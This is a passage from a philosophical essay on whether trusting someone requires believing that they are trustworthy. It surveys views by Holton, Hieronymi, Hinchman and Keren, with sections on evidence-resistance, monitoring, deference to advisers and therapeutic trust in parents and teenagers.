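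Hieronymi concludes that the more someone has to support her trust with reasons about the value of trusting, the less she trusts. Suppose a mother lends her teenage son the car to avoid another trip to the football pitch and to encourage trust between them. Avoiding the trip is obviously a reason for lending the car, not for trusting him. Hieronymi thinks the same is true of encouraging trust. That reason is about trust, but it has no bearing on whether he will drive carefully. If the mother is confident that he will, she may be glad of the extra reason, but she does not need it to trust him. If she couldn't bring herself to lend the car without it, then on Hieronymi's view she does not fully trust him.

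### The friend who asks you to believe her

In the examples so far, the doubtful person had something to do, such as falling or telling a secret. Holton and Hieronymi also discuss a case in which trusting someone may require no action. Suppose people accuse your friend of making a serious mistake at work. She denies it and asks you to trust her. You could give her the benefit of the doubt and treat her as innocent, but she wants you to believe her.

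Holton agrees that nobody can decide to believe something, but he thinks you can decide to trust a speaker to be sincere and knowledgeable before you believe that she is. You then come to believe what she tells you as a result of that decision.

Hieronymi replies that you cannot entrust your beliefs to your friend's word as the student entrusts her body to the circle. The student entrusts her body simply by deciding to fall, so any good reason for falling will do. If you are unsure whether your friend is telling the truth, you cannot decide to believe her in the same way. Loyalty may be an excellent reason to defend her in a meeting, or even to risk your reputation for her. But it has no bearing on whether she made the mistake, so it cannot be your reason for believing that she didn't.

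Holton therefore has to say that deciding to trust your friend causes you to believe her. Hieronymi accepts that people can sometimes cause themselves to believe things, but she thinks such a belief would be unstable. If you were rational and realised that you believed your friend was innocent only because of something that had no bearing on whether she was, you would give up the belief. Keren, who defends a belief requirement on other grounds, adds that Holton's side must explain why the belief would follow every time, given that people can fear something without believing it is dangerous.

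Hieronymi thinks the closest parallel to the doubtful student is someone who isn't sure whether a man is telling the truth but believes what he says because it is likely on other grounds. If you learned that your friend was on holiday when the mistake happened, you could believe she was innocent without settling whether to take her word for it. That would hardly satisfy her, because she asked you to believe her and your belief would rest on the holiday records instead.

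### A recipe for believing at will?

If Holton is right, people seem to have a way of believing things at will. The holidaymaker who would like to believe that her neighbour is watering the plants could phone him and ask. He says he is. She isn't sure he is telling the truth, but she decides to trust him for the sake of a restful fortnight, and she comes to believe what he says.

Holton considers this worry, and thinks the holidaymaker decided to trust her neighbour, not to believe anything. He suggests that what it is rational to do sometimes affects what it is rational to believe, and that belief based on trust may be an example. His limit on trust also makes the recipe less powerful than it looks. It would not win Alston's readers the $500 million, because they would be sure that anyone who told them the United States was still a British colony was joking or confused, and so they could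 not trust that person about it. But it could work on many questions about which a person has no settled view.

Hieronymi agrees that practical reasons sometimes affect what people may rationally believe. If you decide to go to a lecture tomorrow because the topic looks interesting, you will normally also believe that you will go. But that decision makes it likely that you will go, whereas deciding to trust your friend cannot change whether she made the mistake last week. The holidaymaker's decision to trust doesn't get the plants watered either. Hieronymi therefore seems right that Holton has not shown how a belief based on a decision to trust could be rational.

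Still, people do say that they decided to believe a friend, and often they seem to mean it. Perhaps they had stronger grounds than they realised. If your friend has always been honest about her work in the years you have known her, her word may be enough to convince you once you stop imagining ways she might be lying. You might call this deciding to trust her, although her honesty is what convinced you. This would explain why it is much harder to decide to trust a stranger.

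### The friend and the thermometer

Hieronymi's own view has a difficulty. If you believe your friend because you have worked out that what she says is nearly always true, you are treating her like a good thermometer, an image Hieronymi takes from the philosopher Richard Moran. If a good thermometer gives the wrong temperature, you have made a mistake, but it has not betrayed you. So it seems that reasons about the value of trusting cannot support the belief, and that evidence of your friend's reliability supports it but does not make it trust.

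Hieronymi first suggests that you believe your friend because you think she is trustworthy, meaning responsible, competent and well-meaning. But a trickster could think this about an honest woman and use her honesty to predict what she will say. So Hieronymi considers how people form beliefs about their own future actions. Someone who intends to go to tomorrow's lecture expects to be there because of her reasons for going, such as her friendship with the speaker. She does not predict that she will go by studying her own intention, as a psychologist might. Hieronymi thinks that people who trust do something similar with another person's reasons. You believe that your friend will tell you the truth because she has a reason to, above all that you are counting on her, and you take it for granted that she is competent and means well.

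She admits that this suggestion is sketchy, and she does not explain what it is to take someone's goodwill for granted or how that differs from having evidence of it. Still, the suggestion does seem to describe something familiar. A man waiting for his sister at the station may expect her to come because she knows he is waiting, without thinking about how often she has been late.

Hieronymi rejects the simpler view that trust is an ordinary belief plus a special attitude or stance, because she doubts that people could have the right kind of control over such a stance. We often call trust unjustified, which would be odd if it came over people as hunger does. If instead people could adopt it whenever they had some reason to, as they can picture a beach, they could adopt it for money. Trust adopted that way would not show what they think of the person they trust, which is why people care about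 being trusted. Someone can speak insincerely or pretend to trust, but it makes little sense to ask whether her trust itself is insincere.

This is a serious objection to the idea that people can simply adopt trust as a state of mind. It less clearly refutes Holton, since the student in the circle may only be deciding to rely on people she already regards as responsible. But then they learn less from her decision about what she thinks of them than people usually hope to learn when they ask whether someone trusts them.

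### Accepting an invitation

Like Holton, Hinchman thinks that people can trust at will, but he has a different reason for denying that trust requires believing the other person is trustworthy. He thinks such a belief is in tension with trust, because if you have judged that someone is trustworthy, you can rely on your own judgement that she will prove reliable and don't need to trust her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar argument in support of Holton, that if you already believed a friend would be sincere, you wouldn't need to trust her to be.

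Suppose a tourist asks a stranger the way to the cathedral. He could look for signs that she knows the city and judge for himself how likely she is to be right, or he could take her word for it. Hinchman thinks that people who tell us something, give us advice or make us a promise invite us to trust them, and that they accept responsibility for the risk of betrayal. If the tourist accepts the stranger's invitation, they share responsibility for the risk he takes, whereas he alone is responsible if he relies on his own assessment of her.

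Hinchman thinks the will has a role here because the tourist can choose to accept the invitation, even if he also has good evidence that she knows the way. So on Hinchman's view, people can still trust those they consider most trustworthy. They may have plenty of evidence about an old friend, but they should not base their trust on it. They must still be ready to stop trusting her if they find good evidence that she doesn't deserve it.

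Hinchman also argues that a person can betray someone's trust even while doing what they were trusted to do. A man who keeps his promise only because someone forces him to has still betrayed the person who trusted him. Hinchman finds something similar in people's trust in themselves. He imagines a voter, Annie, who has decided which candidate to support. In the queue to vote, she overhears a man with the same upbringing as hers describe how hard it was to give up the political loyalties he was raised with. She finds no mistake in her reasoning and still thinks she should vote as planned, but she worries that she stopped thinking about it too soon. If she goes ahead and later regrets having relied on her judgement, she will have betrayed her own trust by doing what she had trusted herself to do.

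Hinchman's account explains well why a person may feel slighted when someone asks for proof of what she has just told them. She offered her word, and the other person preferred to investigate. The account also fits promises, the one case in which Baier thought people could choose to accept an offer of trust.

When the tourist accepts the invitation, it is unclear whether he comes to believe that the cathedral is to the left or just walks that way. If he just walks, he has only entrusted his afternoon to the stranger. If he believes her, Hieronymi would ask what he thinks shows that she is right. Hinchman answers that if the stranger is in fact reliable, trusting her gives the tourist a reason to believe her that he might not otherwise have had. But the tourist would have felt the same if she had been guessing. This matters only if people need to be able to tell that their reasons for believing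 something are good.

### Which state deserves the word

Holton and Hieronymi agree about much of what happens in the circle. Both think that a student who is unsure whether the others will catch her can decide to let herself fall for the good of the class, and that they may have betrayed her if they let her drop. They also agree that another student might fall because she is confident that the others will catch her. Their disagreement about whether the doubtful student trusts her classmates is partly about which of these states should be called trust.

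Holton's use of the word fits how people talk about new employees, teenagers and friends who have let them down. It would be odd to tell the shopkeeper that he hadn't really trusted the man he gave the till to. Hieronymi's use fits what people want when they ask for trust. The accused friend won't be satisfied if you support her in public but privately wonder whether she did it, and the man at the restaurant has some reason to mind that his companion doubted whether he would come.

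Calling one of the states "full" or "pure" trust does not show that the word fits it better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Victoria McGeer ranks them the other way round, holding that trust is more substantial when the available evidence does not support it. Hieronymi offers her notion as a refinement of ordinary usage and doesn't deny that people also use the word more broadly.

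But Holton and Hieronymi disagree about more than the meaning of "trust" in the case of the accused friend. Holton thinks that someone in doubt can decide to trust the friend for practical reasons and come to believe her as a result. Hieronymi thinks that no rational person could keep a belief that they knew they had acquired in this way.

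## Why trust resists evidence and suffers from checking

People tend to resist believing accusations against someone they trust, and checking on her tends to damage that trust. Many economists and political scientists think that trusting someone just means estimating how likely she is to do something. If they are right, trust should instead follow the evidence, as any good estimate does.

### Trust as an estimate

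The best-known version of this view comes from the sociologist Diego Gambetta. His *Can we trust trust* (1988) defines trust as a level of subjective probability, meaning how likely one person thinks it is that another will do a certain thing. On this definition, a man trusts an acquaintance if he thinks she is likely enough to help him, or at least not harm him, that he would consider cooperating with her. He has to make this estimate before he can check what she does, or without being able to check at all.

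How sure a lender needs to be that he will be repaid depends on what he could gain or lose. Suppose an acquaintance asks him for £100 and promises to pay back £110. He gains £10 if she pays and loses £100 if she doesn't. If he cares only about the money, he should lend it when the chance that she pays, multiplied by £10, is greater than the chance that she doesn't, multiplied by £100. That means being at least 91% sure of her (100/110). If she promises £150, 67% is enough (100/150). If she promises £400, he should lend her the money even if he thinks there is only a 30% chance that she will pay. It would be strange to say that he trusted her then, so a probability high enough to act on does not seem to be enough for trust.

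The political scientist Russell Hardin paid more attention to where such estimates come from. In *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, Hardin (1992) objects that theories of trust usually start from the actual risks and benefits of trusting, whereas people have to decide based on what they know. Someone who had bad experiences early in life may expect little of others, and so miss many chances to gain by cooperating with them.

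In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, Hardin (2002) also offers a reason for expecting someone to be reliable, which he calls "encapsulated interest". A man trusts a woman because he thinks she wants their relationship to continue and so has her own reasons to take his interests seriously. This excludes some people who are merely predictable. A sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears a lawsuit does not care about keeping them as employees, so on Hardin's account they have no reason of this kind to trust him. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who does want to keep them, mainly so that he can have sexual daydreams about them. He may look after their interests well enough to make them stay, yet he hardly seems trustworthy.

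An estimate should change when new evidence arrives. Furlong's *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought* describes the truster in economics as "Bayesian", someone who attaches a probability to every future event that matters to her decisions. Suppose a woman is 95% sure that a friend who hands out a charity's money is honest. A colleague then accuses the friend of stealing some of it, and the woman thinks he would be four times as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false. The odds that her friend is honest fall from 19:1 to 19:4, so she should now be about 83% sure.

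The philosopher Lawrence Becker thought that accounts like these "appear to eliminate what they say they describe". If people should rely on each other exactly as far as the evidence warrants, trusting someone is no different from estimating how reliable they are. *The Value of Trust* (Simpson, 2023) contrasts this with the economist Oliver Williamson's view that calculation drives out trust. Williamson therefore used the word only for relationships with family, friends and lovers, which implies that hardly anyone trusts a colleague or a plumber.

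### Disbelieving an accusation

The woman in the charity example may not react to the accusation as a Bayesian should. If she really trusts her friend, she will probably just disbelieve it. The philosopher Judith Baker pointed out that people in the woman's position do not usually arrive at their belief in the friend's innocence by weighing evidence of honesty against evidence of theft.

Karen Jones thinks trust limits the conclusions people draw about each other. When a friend is late, a suspicious person may decide the friend doesn't care about her feelings, while a trusting one blames the traffic. Jones adds that this makes trusting people easier to fool, because they may not consider the true explanation.

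Victoria McGeer takes an example from George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, in which a plausible rumour spreads that the young doctor Lydgate has taken a bribe. Two of Dorothea's friends want to wait until he produces evidence that clears him. Dorothea refuses, and asks whether they would not like to be the one person who believed in him when no one else did. If she suspended judgement, she would give up part of her friendship with him.

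Someone who thinks trust is an estimate can reply that a very confident estimate also hardly changes in response to new evidence. If the woman had been 99.9% sure of her friend, the colleague's accusation should still have left her about 99.6% sure. But people often trust friends without enough evidence to be that sure. Keren notes that when they disbelieve an accusation against a friend, they often have little evidence that it is false. Paul Faulkner goes further and says that someone who needs evidence to believe that a friend will do something doesn't really trust that friend.

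Baker thought that philosophers should reconsider what makes a belief rational. Most others who discuss the example have concluded instead that an attitude which ignores evidence in this way is probably not a belief.

### Inspecting the roots

Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy. Beliefs usually survive being checked. A man who believes he has paid the gas bill and then finds the receipt will be surer than before. If he goes through his wife's messages to make sure she is faithful and finds nothing suspicious, he may not trust her more. She would say that he had stopped trusting her when he picked up the phone.

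In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman trusts a man to drive straight home from work, but then secretly follows him home to check that he does. By the end, it is hard to say that she still trusts him, although she now has excellent evidence that he did what she trusted him to do.

The truster economists describe may also avoid checking, but Furlong says he does so to keep down the cost of acquiring information, so he won't spend a day investigating a loan of £5. This doesn't explain why people ignore an accusation they have already heard, which they can consider at no extra cost. Nor does it explain why a check that turns up only good news should do any harm.

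In a 2013 paper, Jeremy Wanderer and Leo Townsend ask whether it is rational to trust. If being rational about a friend means examining the evidence about her, and trusting her means not examining it, then it seems nobody can do both.

### Sandy and Evelyn

Keren thinks that something trusting people believe gives them a reason to disregard some of the evidence. He takes the idea of such a reason from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who used it to explain authority. Suppose an air traffic controller tells a pilot to climb. The pilot may have reasons for staying at his current altitude, such as saving fuel or avoiding cloud. The instruction gives him a reason to climb and is also a reason not to act on some of those other considerations. He would misunderstand it if he simply weighed it against them and did whatever seemed best overall. Raz calls a reason that works in both ways "preemptive".

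Keren argues that when people ask others to take their word for something, they offer a preemptive reason to believe it. He compares two speakers, Sandy and Evelyn. Suppose each wants a man to know that the last train isn't running tonight. Sandy says, "Take my word for it." Evelyn shows him the railway's notice instead of asking for his trust. In both cases, the man believes it at once, without considering anything else he knows about the trains.

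Evelyn can reasonably tell the man afterwards that he was right but should have considered all his evidence before making up his mind. If Sandy told him this, she would seem to be taking back what she had asked of him. On Keren's view, both women gave him evidence, but Sandy also claimed to give him a reason not to settle the question by weighing certain other evidence himself.

Keren finds further support in a case about two doctors, Tim and Tom, who have to diagnose the same patient. They could reasonably rely on each other by both examining her, comparing their conclusions and suspending judgement if they disagree. But they cannot knowingly take each other's word for the diagnosis. If Tim found out that Tom believed it only because Tim did, he could no longer believe it on Tom's word.

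The circle alone doesn't explain this, because doctors who compare notes also rely on each other. They can do so because each has kept his own evidence. Keren's explanation is that trusting another doctor's word means setting one's own evidence aside, so if both doctors did this, neither belief would have any support.

### Lowering one's guard

The man who takes Sandy's word risks believing something false, and he could have guarded against this by considering his other evidence. Keren thinks all trust involves forgoing some such precaution. He quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who says to trust someone is "to lower one's guard".

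In Keren's main example, a shop owner switches on a camera to watch an employee before leaving him alone with a full till. She may believe he is honest and use the camera only to be careful, but she does not really trust him with the money. People can firmly believe something and still take every precaution in case they are wrong, especially when they have a lot to lose. So trusting someone must involve more than believing they are trustworthy.

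Whether she trusts the employee depends on her reasons as well as her actions. If she switches on the camera only to make a training film for new staff, he cannot complain that she doesn't trust him. If she meant to watch him but was so nervous that she forgot to switch it on, she has taken no precaution, but she still doesn't trust him. Keren concludes that she trusts him only if she sees a reason against acting on her worries about theft. That reason is preemptive because it counts against acting for certain reasons, but not against doing the same thing for other reasons.

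Keren uses this idea to explain why trust resists evidence and suffers from checking, the two features that seemed to set it apart from belief. A camera protects the till by producing evidence about what the employee is doing. Someone who weighs an accusation against a friend, or goes back over her grounds for trusting him, is also using evidence to protect herself. A reason not to take precautions is therefore a reason not to do either of these things. When she acts on that reason, she will seem to ignore accusations. If she examines her grounds anyway, she has begun to take precautions, and to that extent she trusts him less.

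People sometimes give trust as their reason for ignoring evidence. In another of Keren's examples, a parent hears the baby crying but says they can trust the babysitter, so they should stop thinking about it and watch the show. Keren thinks this counts against Jones's suggestion that trust resists evidence in the way emotions do. Someone afraid of a small dog may forget how often it has been harmless, but once you remind her, she won't cite her fear as a reason to ignore those occasions.

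On this account, people can still think about those they trust. A wife who looks back over twenty years with her husband out of nostalgia, for example, is not guarding against anything. Some precautions are also compatible with trust. Parents who lend their son the car can buy extra insurance and still trust him to drive carefully, but not if they follow him in another car. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that insurance reduces the damage if he lets them down, while following him is meant to make it less likely that he will. A little monitoring also seems compatible with trust, although it is hard to say how much.

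Trust may not return even when a check finds nothing wrong. Keren's explanation is that trustworthy people are partly responding to the trust that others show them. If a wife learns that her husband has read her messages, she may feel less bound to justify his trust. He can foresee this, and may conclude that his checking has made her less trustworthy. This explanation is plausible if she is likely to find out, but much less so if he expects her never to know. His trust may suffer even then, perhaps because he has spent an evening imagining how she might deceive him and finds it hard to stop.

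Simpson's discussion suggests another difficulty for Keren's account. He imagines a group of ruthless businesspeople who secretly agree to raise their prices. One of them has to go first, and she trusts the others to follow because she has worked out that they will profit from it. Presumably she would check their prices every morning and lose her trust at the first sign of cheating. Keren would have to say that she relies on them without trusting them. Simpson thinks there are several kinds of trust, some that follow the evidence and some that go beyond it. If so, Keren has explained one important kind.

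### Where the belief comes in

So far, nothing in the account requires a belief. Someone could have a preemptive reason not to take precautions, whatever he thinks of the other person. Keren imagines an army captain who is worried about distrust in his unit and orders a sergeant to act as if he trusts Private Smith. The order gives the sergeant a reason not to check up on Smith, and he may obey it without trusting Smith at all.

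Keren infers that the reason has to come from what the truster believes about the person she trusts. If she believes that a speaker is honest, competent and better placed to judge than she is, she has a reason not to rely on her own weighing of the evidence. If she believes that a babysitter means well and will be especially careful because the parents are depending on her, she has a reason not to keep phoning. On Keren's account, one person therefore trusts another to do something only if

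1. she believes that the other is trustworthy in that matter,
2. she sees this as giving her a reason to rely on the other without taking precautions, and
3. she responds to that reason.

The shop owner with the camera meets the first condition but fails the third, so trust is not only a belief. The sergeant acts on a reason against taking precautions, but he fails the first condition, so he doesn't trust Smith. Keren doesn't claim that the three conditions are sufficient, and he allows that trust may also include some feeling.

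Belief may not be the only source of the right kind of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people sometimes refuse to monitor others out of respect. Holton's shopkeeper might leave the camera off because he thinks spying on employees is degrading, even though he isn't sure that this one is honest. His reason concerns how to treat the employee, so he is not much like the sergeant. Keren could answer that respect gives the shopkeeper a reason not to spy, but no reason to discount what he already knows. If the till is £20 short one evening, a shopkeeper who believes the man is honest will look for an innocent explanation, while one who has only decided to respect his privacy has no particular reason to do so.

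Keren's other argument that trust involves belief comes from cases of speaker-trust, in which people take someone's word for something. They end up believing what she told them, and Keren objected to Holton that a non-doxastic account must explain why this always happens. Faulkner once suggested that someone who trusts a speaker may accept what she says without believing it, treating it as true only for some purposes. But he admitted that this would not satisfy most speakers, and he later agreed that trusting a speaker involves believing her.

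A non-doxastic account must also explain how people can keep a belief based on trust once they think about where it came from. Suppose David believes that a shop has closed because Susan told him so and he trusts her. If Winters is right, David cannot keep this belief while thinking that what caused it had nothing to do with whether it is true. Yet he can comfortably say he believes it because he trusts Susan. This is easy to understand if he thinks she is trustworthy, because he can regard her word as good evidence. If he doesn't, he needs other evidence that the shop has closed, and then his belief no longer depends on trusting her.

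Faulkner answers that when David visibly depends on Susan for the truth, he gives her a reason to tell it. On his view, trusting her includes presuming that she will act on that reason, and this presumption makes it reasonable for David to believe her. But a presumption strong enough to do this is hard to distinguish from a belief that Susan will be truthful on this occasion. Faulkner's answer also seems to fit conversations better than other cases. If David reads about the shop in a letter Susan wrote to someone else last year, his trust cannot have given her a reason to be careful.

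### An adviser who is right nine times in ten

Keren argues that it is often wise to disregard evidence, though his three conditions don't settle this. Someone who takes a speaker's word makes her belief less sensitive to her own evidence but more sensitive to the speaker's, which may be worthwhile when the speaker knows more. Raz and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski similarly argue that people will sometimes make fewer mistakes if they let the judgement of an authority or expert replace their own.

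To see how this can happen, suppose a woman answers many yes-or-no questions. She gets 70% right by herself, and her adviser gets 90% right. Their mistakes are independent, so the adviser does no worse on the questions she gets wrong. The average results per 100 questions are as follows.

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman right** | 63 | 7 |
| **Woman wrong** | 27 | 3 |

The woman and her adviser disagree about 34 questions, and the adviser is right about 27 of them (79%). If the woman always defers, she gets 90 right. If she overrides the adviser whenever they disagree, she gets 70 right, the same as if she hadn't asked. If she overrides the adviser in half of these cases, chosen at random, she gets 80 right on average.

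People override an adviser when their own answer seems obviously correct. But unless their certainty is a good guide to when they are right, they will do no better than by overriding at random.

Still, deferring does no better in this example than weighing both opinions correctly. Someone who knew these figures and weighed the two answers properly would side with the adviser every time, because 79% is more than 21%. But the woman gains no correct answers by weighing, and she may lose some if she overrates her own judgement.

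Her own opinion still helps her decide how confident to be. When she and the adviser agree, they are right about 95% of the time (63/66). Suppose she should have an operation only if she is at least 90% sure that she needs it. She should go ahead when they both think she needs it and hesitate when only the adviser does. If she ignored her own opinion, she would be 90% sure in both cases and would go ahead in both.

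The example leaves out how sure the woman and the adviser are about each question. Suppose the adviser is confident about 80 of the 100 questions and gets 78 of those right. She is unsure about the other 20 and gets only 12 right, which still makes 90. The woman gets 70% right in both groups. If she can tell when the adviser is unsure, she should defer on the 80 and use her own judgement on the 20. She will then get 78 + 14 = 92 right, two more than if she always deferred. She could do even better if she knew which of her own answers to be confident about.

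The assumption that their mistakes are independent matters less. Without it, the 79% would change, but always deferring would still give 90% and always overriding 70%. The assumption that the adviser's mistakes are innocent matters more. A financial adviser might be right nine times in ten and mislead her clients only about the products that earn her a commission. Despite her excellent record, her clients would be wrong to defer to her about those products.

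### When evidence should get through

Keren's account may seem to permit dogmatism. If believing that someone is trustworthy gives people a reason to disregard evidence against him, they could apparently go on trusting him whatever he did. For example, a man who follows a fraudulent healer might believe that the healer is trustworthy, see this as a reason not to look into the deaths of the healer's patients, and not look into them. He would seem to meet all three of Keren's conditions.

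Keren can reply that the follower does trust the healer, but that this doesn't make his beliefs reasonable. On Keren's view, a belief formed by trusting a speaker is justified only if the belief that the speaker is trustworthy is justified too. That second belief may rest on someone else's word, but its justification must eventually rest on beliefs that don't depend on trust. If the follower thinks the healer is honest only because the healer says so, nothing he believes on the healer's word is justified.

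Keren also says that preemptive reasons differ in how strong they are and how much they exclude. If a neighbour went to last night's council meeting, you may take her word for what happened without weighing your other evidence, but you don't have to. An expert usually has more evidence and is better at judging it, so it may be irresponsible to form your own opinion instead. Neither gives you a reason to ignore everything else. A pharmacist's advice about a dose may replace your own guess about the dose, but it doesn't give you a reason to ignore signs that she is drunk.

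This suggests that when people take a speaker's word, they can set aside their own evidence about the question, but not evidence about whether the speaker is honest and competent. In the adviser example, the woman's opinions are no reason to doubt the 90% figure, but news that someone has bribed the adviser would be a reason to doubt it.

The rule doesn't help with the accused friend. An accusation that she stole the charity's money is evidence about her honesty, yet people who trust her dismiss it. Keren says that trust in a friend comes in degrees and may leave people somewhat responsive to such evidence, but he doesn't say how strong the evidence has to be before they should start weighing it.

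Raz's distinction between clear mistakes and great ones, which he drew in discussing authority, may help. Someone who adds up thirty whole numbers and gets a fraction has clearly made a mistake, although the total may be nearly right. If the total is a whole number but wrong by several thousand, discovering the mistake may require redoing the entire sum. People can respond to clear mistakes without redoing the work they left to someone else.

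In the same way, parents can trust a babysitter and still respond to some evidence. Babies cry with good babysitters too, so crying is weak evidence against the babysitter. If the smoke alarm goes off, the parents should go and look, and they can do so without first reassessing the babysitter's character. The woman whose friend handles the charity's money could ignore gossip, but not a bank statement showing payments to the friend's own account.

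This leaves the problem of small signs that matter only when someone adds them up. If a business partner steals £50 a week, each shortfall may seem to have an innocent explanation, and someone who trusts him will supply one every time. Organisations often deal with this by auditing everyone's accounts once a year. The audit is still a precaution, but the partner can't take it as a sign that anyone has begun to doubt him. Friends have no such routine, and introducing one would probably damage the friendship.

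Keren distinguishes whether trust is rational from whether the belief it involves is justified. He imagines a young man who trusts his first love to be faithful, although he has no good evidence that she will be. His belief that she is trustworthy is unjustified, but if love cannot flourish without trust, it may still be rational for him, all things considered, to trust her. Dorothea's friendship with Lydgate may also make it rational for her to trust him. But if he tells her that he took no bribe, she is justified in believing him only if she has good grounds for thinking he is honest.

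## Trusting people to make them trustworthy

On Keren's account, trusting a person requires believing that she is trustworthy. But parents sometimes seem to trust a child without believing this. Karen Jones describes parents who leave their teenage daughter to look after the house, although she has failed at similar responsibilities before. They hope that trusting her will eventually make her more responsible.

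Philosophers call trusting people to make them trustworthy "therapeutic trust", a term that goes back to a 1960 article by H. J. N. Horsburgh. Holton's shopkeeper has a similar aim when he leaves a man convicted of theft in charge of the till. *Trust, hope and empowerment* (McGeer 2008) describes parents who let their teenagers have the house or the car "believing that their offspring may well abuse their trust", but hoping that it will do some good "in the fullness of time" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

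Keren's idea that trust gives people a reason to disregard evidence may explain why they dismiss accusations against a friend, but he admits that it is little help here. These parents aren't disregarding the evidence, because they remember what happened last time, and that is partly why they want to trust their daughter now.

### Esteem and hope

The parents' plan makes sense only if people become more reliable when others trust them. Philip Pettit thinks they often do, because they want others to think well of them. In *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (2004), he explains that trusting someone in the full sense means letting her see that you are relying on her, and expecting this to give her more reason to be reliable. You might expect this because you think she is trustworthy, or because you think she wants esteem. By trusting her, you show or promise her your good opinion, which she will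 not want to lose. The daughter might therefore look after the house even if she cares little about it, because she likes her parents to think of her as an adult.

It is hard for parents to have this reason in mind and still trust her. Suppose they think she isn't dependable but loves praise, and they leave her the keys for that reason alone. They then lack the good opinion of her that leaving the keys is meant to show. If she found out, she would realise she had no esteem to lose and might as well have a party, so the plan works only if she doesn't know about it. The parents would also be relying on her vanity much as a trickster relies on his victim's greed, and Holton's trickster does not trust his victim.

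Pettit can reply that people often have both beliefs. Parents who think their daughter is fairly dependable may also know that she would hate to disappoint them, and there is nothing underhand about that. But in therapeutic trust the parents seriously doubt that she is dependable, and the more they doubt it, the more they have to count on her wish for esteem.

McGeer thinks hope can do what Pettit expects esteem to do. Parents who trust their daughter in a hopeful way show her a better version of herself. She may like it and begin to think she could live up to it. Unlike the parents who count on her vanity, they can tell her what they are doing. They can say that last time went badly but that they think she can manage it now, and saying so will probably help.

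People can hope for things they don't expect, so parents can be hopeful without believing that the weekend will go well. But they can hope badly. McGeer, in *The Art of Good Hope*, treats questions about whether hope is rational as questions about what it means to hope well. If parents picture their daughter as quite different from who she is, they will probably give her more responsibility than she can manage, and she may end up less confident than before.

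Both explanations are psychological claims that may be true of only some teenagers. A girl who doesn't care what her parents think and is sure that she ruins everything may not respond to either esteem or hope.

### When the decision is itself evidence

Suppose the parents want to go away for a weekend. Compared with staying at home, going away is worth 10 to them if the house is fine when they return and −15 if it isn't. If *p* is the chance that the house will be fine, they should go when 10*p* is greater than 15(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 60%.

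They could ask a neighbour to check on their daughter every evening. She would resent this and leave the worrying to him, so the chance that the house would be fine is only 50%. If they left her in charge without asking him, she would try harder, and the chance is 70%.

| What the parents do | Chance that the house is fine | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | – | 0 |
| Go away and have her watched | 50% | 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 |
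| Go away and trust her with the house | 70% | 7 − 4.5 = +2.5 |

If somebody was always watching her in the past, her record shows only how she behaves when watched. Parents who relied on it would put her chance of behaving well at 50% and stay at home, overlooking the effect of their decision on her behaviour.

Normally, the benefits of trusting someone are not evidence that she will do what you trust her to do. In this example one of them is, because leaving the daughter in charge makes her more likely to look after the house. That gives the parents a practical reason to leave her in charge and, once they have decided to do so, a reason to think the house will be fine. In that respect, leaving her in charge is more like deciding to go to a lecture than like deciding to trust the accused friend.

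The parents' practical reasons only partly coincide with the evidence. If the weekend were worth 30 to them instead of 10, they would have a much better reason to go, and going would be worthwhile even with a 35% chance of success. But they would have no more reason to think that their daughter would cope. And in the original example, the evidence supports only 70% confidence that she will, so the parents would still have some doubts.

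It also matters what the daughter is responding to. If she makes an effort because she has the keys, her parents can hand them over while they still doubt her, and become more confident afterward. But perhaps she can tell what her parents really think, and makes the effort only if they are confident in her. Then her chance of success is 50% as long as they doubt her and 70% once they don't. Either attitude would fit the evidence once they had it, much as you would be right to believe that Peels's mind-reader will pay you $10 if you believe it. The parents could stay confident even if they knew where their confidence came from, since it does make success more likely. But they would first have to become confident, and if they doubt her now, the evidence supports their doubt.

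Therapeutic trust may also take longer to work. Suppose that leaving the daughter in charge keeps the chance at 50% this weekend but raises it to 70% on later weekends. The parents lose 2.5 on average the first time and gain 2.5 each time after that, so they come out ahead from the third weekend on. This gives them a good reason to start now, but the reason is not evidence about the coming weekend. The phrase "in the fullness of time" suggests that the parents in McGeer's example are in this position. This version is harder to explain if trust includes a belief about what the daughter will do.

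### Trust without belief

Holton, Jones and Faulkner think therapeutic trust is trust without belief. Jones had earlier described trust as a kind of optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, but she later accepted that the optimism can be missing. On this later view, the parents think their daughter ought to look after the house, but need not be optimistic that she will.

This explains why they could feel let down by a party they half expected. But people also think burglars ought to leave their houses alone, and they don't trust burglars to do so. Jones's parents differ because they also rely on their daughter. Holton holds that nobody can trust someone they believe will fail them. McGeer's description is also consistent with this, because the parents she describes believe only that their children *may* abuse their trust.

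If Holton, Jones and Faulkner are right, the parents can reasonably trust their daughter even though they have little evidence that she is trustworthy. They need a good reason to trust her, but the good their trust may do her could be enough.

### Giving her a chance

Hieronymi would say that the parents entrust the house to their daughter without fully trusting her. Hieronymi can still explain why this might work. She points out that someone who knows that another person's doubts about him are reasonable may welcome her willingness to take a risk on him, and may be inspired to earn her trust. A daughter who flooded the bathroom last time may feel this way. She might well say that her parents were giving her a chance, which suggests she doesn't think they fully trust her yet.

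Hieronymi also notes that people who have decided to take such a risk tell themselves that the other person will probably fail them, so that it will hurt less. The parents may spend the drive telling each other that there is bound to be a party. Hieronymi takes this as a sign that people expect to feel less betrayed if they believe less. She adds that the attempt usually fails, and the parents go on hoping, because wanting to avoid betrayal is no reason to think that the other person will fail them.

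A reviewer of Hieronymi's article suggested that people in such cases may be left with a hope rather than a belief, and asked why they could not adopt a hope because it would be good to have. Hieronymi answers with her general argument that trust adopted for its benefits would not show what people think of the person they trust. That matters a great deal to the accused friend, who wants to know whether you believe her, but it seems to matter less to the daughter, who already knows what her parents think of her record.

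On Hieronymi's view, the parents may still trust their daughter to some extent. Hieronymi thinks that when people entrust something to someone, they typically have some confidence in that person and use other reasons to make up the rest. The parents' decision may add to their confidence, because relying on their daughter gives her a reason to be careful. But they can expect her to act on that reason only if they assume she is competent and means well, and her record makes this harder to assume.

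### Believing that she will respond

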